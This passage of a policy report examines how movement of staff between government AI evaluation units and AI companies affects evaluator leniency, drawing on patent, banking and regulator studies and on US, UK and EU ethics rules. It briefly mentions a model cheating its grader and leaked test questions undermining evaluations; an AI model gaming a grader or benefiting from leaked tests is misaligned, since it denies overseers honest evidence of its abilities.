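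The court rulings suggest that American prosecutors might struggle to charge the leak of a government test as wire fraud, because the test's value also lies in helping the government do its job. Other laws or contracts might still apply.

### Which findings apply to AI evaluators

An AI company's engineers see some of an evaluator's work, such as a new way around a model's safeguards. They may want to hire the evaluator who found it, because AI companies need people with that skill. The hope of a job could make evaluators try harder, as it did for Moody's analysts.

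But it is much harder to see how carefully an evaluator searched before reporting that they had found nothing. Evaluators, like patent examiners, have a lot of freedom in how thoroughly they search, and a company close to a release date would usually prefer them to stop. An ambitious evaluator might therefore focus on impressive attacks and neglect the slower work of ruling out a dangerous ability. Their record would look excellent, and the unit might not notice what they had missed.

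The small number of employers makes this problem worse for AI evaluators. A patent examiner can choose among many law firms, but an evaluator who wants to work on frontier models has only a few possible employers and may have tested all of them. Tabakovic and Wollmann detected bias by comparing how examiners treated different firms. That method would not detect bias if evaluators were slightly lenient to every company because any of them might offer a job.

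The pay gap is also wider in AI than in patents. After two years, a patent examiner earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly hired patent attorney can earn up to $160,000, or roughly one and a half to two times as much. In the closest AI comparison, the company job pays about three times as much, before counting shares. A wider gap strengthens the temptation to please a company, but also the incentive to become good enough for it to hire. The studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

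A government can influence how the prospect of an industry job affects evaluators by making careful work easier to see. Moody's has a separate team to correct ratings, and an evaluation unit could similarly have different staff repeat a sample of its tests with more time and record what the first team missed. Repeating one evaluation in ten with twice the effort would add about 20% to the unit's testing work. The results would help thorough evaluators build a reputation for thoroughness and show which evaluators often stopped too early.

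### Moves between AI institutes and companies

The direct evidence on AI evaluators is anecdotal. No public dataset appears to track how many have moved between government institutes and AI companies, or whether they tested models differently before they moved. Known cases include Geoffrey Irving's move from Google DeepMind to AISI and Simon Möller's from Google to the AI Office. Both went into government, so neither case shows how the hope of a company job affects an evaluator.

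In September 2026, Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, a British government research funding agency, after joining Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reports that members of Parliament wanted to know how the conflict of interest had been cleared. The case shows that moves from government to AI companies can embarrass a government, but Clifford wasn't an evaluator, and his case doesn't show whether AISI's staff are lenient.

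*Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps links between about 60 prominent people and 40 organisations in frontier AI and describes the network as small and dense. The map covers leaders, so a junior evaluator who moves to a company would probably not appear in it.

Even with good records, a study like the one on patents would be difficult. Suppose evaluators clear 67% of models from most companies but 77% from their future employers. A researcher would need about 310 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A unit that tested 30 models a year would take more than 20 years to complete 620 evaluations, and few of them would involve a future employer. Repeat tests and models with planted flaws would reveal leniency much sooner.

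*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that leaving regulation to other agencies helps the institutes work with companies. This separation might also reduce evaluators' incentive to be lenient, because an evaluator who can't block a release has less to offer a future employer. But a favourable test result is still valuable to a company if ministers or customers rely on it.

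### The case for letting people move

The strongest argument for letting staff move between government and industry is that a talented researcher may be more willing to spend three years in government if it leads to a good job afterwards. Bank regulators already struggle to keep talented staff. Lucca and colleagues estimate that 88% of staff who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. They also estimate that people with advanced degrees leave about two years sooner than others. Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports their warning that limiting moves between regulators and banks could make it even harder to attract and keep the best people.

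Kempf found that analysts at Moody's became more accurate when their chances of getting a job at a bank improved. This suggests that banning government evaluators from taking company jobs could lower the quality of their work, unless the government rewarded good work in another way, such as with promotion to a senior technical grade.

Evaluators who move to AI companies could also make those companies safer. They might persuade colleagues to repeat tests with surprising results, distrust low scores and look for dangerous abilities earlier in training. They would know what evidence the government finds convincing, which could save both sides time. *Pathways to AGI* describes the movement of key people between AI organisations as one way knowledge spreads, and safety practices could spread this way just as training methods do.

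Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens, and firms can also put the knowledge to worse uses. KPMG also said it wanted to improve its audits, but it had Sweet help prepare staff for inspectors' questions and explain why the PCAOB had chosen certain audits, which could make the firm look better without improving its work. An AI company could likewise ask a former evaluator how to design safer models or how to write a safety argument that government staff would accept.

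Companies can get much of the useful knowledge without hiring government evaluators. They can use AISI's published research and free evaluation software, and government evaluators already tell them which attacks worked on their models. But a former evaluator on a company's staff can also argue with a manager who wants to release a model within days. To find out how often that happens, a government evaluation unit could ask its former staff, a year after they join a company, which of the company's safety practices they had managed to change.

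## Cooling-off periods, recusal and confidentiality

People who move between an AI company and a government unit take knowledge with them. Conflict-of-interest law only partly addresses this. Legislators wrote most of it with lobbying and government contracts in mind, so it limits what officials own and whom they contact more than how they use what they know.

### Joining from an AI company

Evaluators at CAISI must file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and again every year. They have to list what they own but not how much it is worth, so an ethics official who reads "Alphabet shares" has to ask whether they are worth $2,000 or $2 million.

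If the shares conflict with the job, the agency can tell the evaluator to sell them. US law lets the evaluator defer the tax on the gain. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules across the executive branch, can issue a certificate before the sale, and the evaluator then has 60 days after the sale to put the proceeds into government bonds or a diversified fund. For example, a recruit who sells shares for $1 million that were worth $200,000 when they received them would normally owe $160,000 at a 20% rate. If they use the certificate and reinvest all the proceeds, they owe nothing until they sell the new investment. The deferral doesn't replace any unvested shares they gave up by resigning.

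The UK doesn't appear to offer civil servants a similar tax deferral. AISI's recruits declare their interests to their department, which decides what they must sell or what work they must stay out of. EU staff may not keep a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake is large enough to impair their independence.

Even after selling their shares, recruits must normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year under federal ethics rules, or for two years if the company gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 before they joined the government. An agency can waive the one-year rule if it needs the person badly enough. A bill described in Compliance Week's *Legislation Seeks Curbs on Regulatory Revolving Door* would go further, requiring senior financial regulators to stay out of decisions that benefit anyone they had worked for in the two years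 before joining.

When an evaluator is recused for a year, the evaluation unit loses few hours of work but a lot of expertise. If the unit divides its testing equally among five companies, as in the earlier example, a former Google engineer is barred from only 12% of the job. But that engineer is also the person most likely to notice what Google has left out of a safety argument, and their knowledge will be a year old by the time they are allowed to read one.

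### Conflicts during the job

The main American safeguard during service is section 208, the criminal recusal law that the Office of Legal Counsel relied on in its March opinion on company shares. It covers the financial interests of employees, their spouses and minor children, and any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. Small holdings are exempt, so an evaluator can test a listed company's model while owning up to $15,000 of its shares.

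Ethics rules apply even earlier in a job search, requiring evaluators to stop working on a company's models as soon as they send it their CV. Someone who applied to three of the five companies would have to give up 36% of their work. Their manager would soon guess why, so evaluators have a reason not to disclose their applications.

Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* listed two for the 2026 financial year by August. That could mean that most people comply or that few violators get caught.

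A larger weakness is that these rules apply only once someone starts looking for a job. Patent examiners appear to have favoured possible employers well before that, and no law could make evaluators recuse themselves from work on every company they might later want to join.

### Leaving for an AI company

Suppose an evaluator with three years' experience, who manages nobody and has tested models from all the leading companies, accepts a job at one of those companies improving its safeguards. The restrictions they face depend on which government they work for.

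| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they start at once? | Yes | Only once their department approves | Only once the Commission approves or its deadline passes |
| What can the government forbid? | Some contact with officials on the company's behalf | Some kinds of work or lobbying, or starting before a set date | The job itself, for up to two years after they leave |
| What does it record? | Very little at this level | An application and a decision, usually unpublished | A declaration and any decision |

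The CAISI evaluator could start the following Monday. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 207* restricts whom former officials contact, not where they work. It has three main bars:

- **For life**, they may not try to influence any federal agency or court, on the company's behalf, about a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially. An evaluation of a named model would probably count.
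- **For two years**, the same applies to specific matters that were under their official responsibility in their last year, even if they did no work on them. Someone who manages nobody will have few of these.
- **For one year**, senior staff may not contact their old agency on behalf of anyone seeking official action from it, whatever the subject.

The one-year bar mostly depends on pay. It applies to anyone whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of the rate for Executive Schedule level II, or $197,220 in 2026. Basic pay excludes the supplement that federal staff get for working in an expensive city. NIST's scale adds 33.94% for Washington, so a CAISI evaluator earning $187,093 there has basic pay of about $139,700, well below the threshold.

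Special pay could bring CAISI staff under the one-year bar. ModernAction's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) summarises an August rule that makes it easier for agencies to pay more for critical jobs and clarifies when the higher rate counts as basic pay. If CAISI used this authority to pay someone $220,000, the bar would probably apply to them. The Office of Government Ethics can waive the bar for particular posts if the bar makes hiring too difficult and a waiver wouldn't create a risk of undue influence.

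Even senior staff can help their new employer in private. As Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao explain in *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a former SEC lawyer under the one-year bar can't write to the SEC or sit in a meeting with its staff, but can coach the colleagues who do. Section 207 likewise wouldn't stop a former evaluator from telling their new employer how CAISI chooses its tests, though confidentiality rules might.

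There is also an exemption for scientific and technical information. In an earlier version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for scientific and technological information* (2003), former officials could supply facts under the agency's procedures, but senior ones were not to argue for a proposal. Under that approach, a former evaluator could explain to CAISI how a new safeguard works but not press CAISI to accept it as adequate.

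The AISI evaluator needs permission to join the company, because they have dealt with it officially and seen its rivals' secrets. Under the UK's Business Appointment Rules, their department can approve the move, attach conditions or impose a waiting period. For staff below the senior civil service, the rules normally apply for a year after they leave. The rules are part of the employment contract, not a statute, and a court might refuse to enforce a long ban as an unreasonable restraint of trade.

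An advisory committee handled the most senior cases until the government closed it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission now handles cases involving senior officials, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards handles those involving former ministers. The change doesn't affect this evaluator, whose department would have decided the case anyway.

The AI Office evaluator faces the strongest rule on paper. Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, former staff must declare any new work in the first two years after they leave. If the work relates to what they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's interests, the Commission may forbid it or set conditions. If the Commission doesn't respond within 30 working days, the work is allowed. In practice the Commission seldom refuses. The European Ombudsman examined 100 of its decisions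 on staff moves in an inquiry that ended in 2022, and the Commission had forbidden the move in only two.

American law has a stricter rule for bank examiners. A senior examiner who had continuing responsibility for a large bank during at least two of their last 12 months in the job may not work for that bank for a year after leaving. The examiner can still join a competitor.

A cooling-off rule that barred evaluators from joining any company whose models they had evaluated would penalise rotation, which is meant to protect their independence. An evaluator who worked on only one company's models would lose one possible employer, but one who rotated among all five companies might lose all of them. A government could instead apply the ban only to the person who led a company's most recent evaluation.

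### How the rules affect officials' decisions

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the American pay threshold to see how much officials value a future job in industry. If officials want to avoid the one-year bar, unusually many should earn just under the threshold. The researchers used nearly 22 million annual payroll records from 2004 to 2021 to estimate how many people would have earned each salary without the threshold, allowing for the usual crowding at the top of each pay grade.

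In 35 of 151 agencies, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found a significant cluster of employees just below the pay threshold. About 31% of employees in those agencies who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold seem to have held their pay down, some by passing up promotions. The marginal employee gave up about $11,000 a year. SEC staff were exempt from the bar until 2014, and the cluster appeared there only afterwards, which supports this explanation.

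This is good evidence that many officials think about industry jobs long before they leave, but weaker evidence that they are lenient with companies. The 35 agencies had about half as many paperwork regulations as comparable agencies, but the two groups differ in their independence and in the industries they oversee. Having fewer regulations also doesn't necessarily mean an agency is favouring anyone.

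The researchers then built a model to estimate what other policies would do.

| Change | Effect on leniency | Effect on recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year bar | Up 1.3% | Up 0.1% |
| Extend it to two years | Down 0.1% | Slightly down |
| Double the cost to officials of being lenient | Down 50% | Down 3% |

The exact figures are uncertain. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, which appears to describe a different draft, puts the rise in leniency from abolishing the bar at almost 3%. But the pattern is plausible, because officials can avoid a ban by staying under the threshold but can't easily avoid closer monitoring. That is a reason for an evaluation unit to repeat a sample of tests rather than lengthen a ban on contact.

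Congressional staff also seem to avoid such thresholds. After a law restricted lobbying by better-paid former staff, more people moved into jobs paying just under its limit, according to PoliSciData. Those people were later more likely to become lobbyists than similar colleagues who hadn't stayed under the limit. A rule for evaluators should therefore depend on which tests they have seen rather than on their pay.

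Studies of policy outcomes have found mixed results. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) studied the state commissioners who regulate American electricity prices. States adopted revolving-door laws at different times, so the study could compare price changes in states that had just adopted one with changes elsewhere between 1960 and 1996. Industrial prices were 5% to 9% lower in the first four years after a law passed, and then the difference disappeared. Household and commercial prices didn't change significantly. Law and Long suggest that utilities' rising costs eventually had to be passed on to customers, and that the companies may have found other ways to influence commissioners.

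A study of officials who issue municipal bonds is more encouraging. According to *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026), Brancaccio and Kang compared states before and after they restricted these officials' later jobs. The bonds became simpler, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence. Bond officials resemble AI evaluators more than elected politicians do, because they make technical choices that outsiders find hard to check.

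### Whether strict rules deter good applicants

The usual objection to these rules is that the best candidates have the most to lose from them. Law and Long found some support for this among 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those whose states barred them from working on their old cases had served about three years less, against an average of 6.6 years, and were much less likely to go into the private sector. Their earlier paper, *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011), also found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise. The sample is small, and states with these laws may differ in other ways, as they acknowledge for the later study.

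Fisman and colleagues studied a larger sample, state legislators from 1968 to 2022. After a state passed a revolving-door law, the average number of new candidates fell by about 15% (0.14 from 0.92). The decline was steeper among moderates, perhaps because people with strong political convictions care less about a later lobbying job. The results on candidates' quality were mixed, and an Italian study found that restrictions raised the education level of local politicians.

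The two American studies found opposite effects on how long people stay. Commissioners left sooner, while legislators became 3.7 percentage points more likely to seek re-election. The type of restriction may explain this. A fixed wait before lobbying is the same length whenever someone leaves, so they have a reason to put off leaving. But if officials can't work on their old cases after they leave, every new case rules out another possible job. An evaluation unit that barred people from joining any company whose models they had tested could therefore encourage them to leave early.

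Findings about commissioners and legislators may not apply to machine learning engineers, and nobody appears to have studied how such rules affect applications to AI institutes. The tiny recruitment effects that Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate are only mildly reassuring, because their model counts recruits without considering their ability and the rule they studied is a mild one that leaves people free to take the job.

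A strict ban would probably deter engineers who plan to return to an AI company and young researchers who want to keep their options open. A government trying to do without the revolving door might accept losing most of those engineers. Losing the young researchers would be more serious, because they are the people it hopes to train and keep. The legislators' results also suggest that those still willing to apply might have unusually strong views about AI, which companies could use to dismiss the evaluators' findings.

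Governments could pay departing evaluators during their cooling-off periods. Suppose AISI loses 20 technical staff a year, half of them to AI companies, and pays those ten for six months at a salary of £115,000 a year. That would cost £575,000 a year, or about 1% of its budget.

The payment would cover much less of the evaluator's loss. If a CAISI evaluator on $187,093 has an offer of $560,000, the top of Anthropic's 2025 salary range, an unpaid year out costs them $560,000. On government pay, a year out costs them about $373,000, before counting shares, and three months would cost about $93,000. Shortening the wait therefore helps recruitment more than paying evaluators through a long one.

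The cooling-off period needs to last only until the evaluator's knowledge of the tests is no longer useful. If a unit replaces its main tests every six months, a two-year ban adds little protection over a much shorter one. The evaluator could also spend the period on government work that involves no confidential tests, such as teaching newcomers to diagnose old failed runs. The unit would then get some work in return for the evaluator's pay, and the evaluator's skills would fade less than if they stayed at home.

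### What a new recruit may teach colleagues

A former company engineer is usually bound by a secrecy agreement, and trade-secret law applies even without one. Courts in the UK and the US generally let people use the skill and general knowledge they gained in a job, but not their employer's secrets. The two can be hard to tell apart in AI. An engineer may show colleagues how to spot a model cheating its grader, but probably may not describe the grader their old company built or the data mixture that fixed the problem.

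American law protects people who confidentially tell the government a trade secret to report a suspected crime, but it would not protect someone who shared one in an ordinary training session. Even a careful question can reveal a secret. If a former OpenAI engineer asks Google whether it has tried an unusual training method, Google may guess that the idea came from OpenAI.

A unit's access agreement with a company could list the subjects that the company's former staff may discuss with government evaluators. Companies might agree to list older methods, since lawyers on both sides would then have to guess less about what is allowed.

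Some exit agreements also restrict criticism. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares. It dropped the practice in 2024 after journalists reported it. A unit should check whether a recruit has made such a promise before asking them to sign a report that criticizes their former employer.

Notice periods mainly delay a recruit's start. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some British staff not to join a competitor for up to a year. A government may be able to persuade a company to release someone early, because it isn't a competitor. If it can't, the recruit arrives with out-of-date knowledge. This is less of a problem for CAISI's San Francisco office, because California courts generally won't enforce bans on joining a competitor.

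### What a departing evaluator takes away

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most work on access to AI models has neglected evaluators' secrets. They define the problem using four sets of information. *P*(C) is what the company wants to keep private and *R*(E) is what the evaluator needs from the company. *P*(E) and *R*(C) are the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

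*P*(C) ∩ *R*(E) ≠ ∅ and *P*(E) ∩ *R*(C) ≠ ∅

For example, an evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, which the company would rather not share, and the company wants details of a test that the evaluator must keep secret.

According to Bucknall and colleagues, testers tried OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark and held back the fully private set because of the risk that the company would log the questions. Technical protections such as encryption could reduce this risk, but they can't protect a test that an evaluator remembers.

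A departing evaluator may also know how rival companies' safeguards work. Those companies could stop sharing unreleased models if they thought evaluators would take their secrets to a competitor.

EU and UK staff must keep protecting confidential information after they leave, and the UK's Official Secrets Act can make some damaging disclosures about security or crime a criminal offence. A US criminal law forbids "an officer or employee" to reveal companies' trade secrets, but it is less clear how far that wording covers people who have left. CAISI would do better to rely on a written agreement that names the tests, methods and company information an evaluator must protect.

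Such promises are hard to enforce, because a former evaluator can steer a colleague towards the right weakness without mentioning a test. A unit can limit the damage by restricting what each person sees. If every evaluator sees all the tasks, the first departure exposes the whole collection. If each sees a different random quarter, one departure exposes 25%. But five departures expose

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

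or about 76%, so the unit still has to keep writing new tasks. It should write them fastest in the areas that the people who left knew best.

Access logs help the unit decide which tasks to replace and can reveal unusual copying before someone resigns. They might have exposed the inspector who took files to KPMG, but they would not have caught the one who read a list over the phone. The unit could also give evaluators slightly different versions of a few tasks, so that a model's familiarity with one version would point to the source of a leak.

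The new employer could also agree, as a condition of receiving detailed test results, to keep former evaluators away for six months from its preparations for government tests, and to name the manager responsible. The evaluator could still start work and improve the company's safeguards in other areas. The government could probably secure this agreement more easily than a ban on hiring, and could check compliance by asking the company which projects the person had joined.
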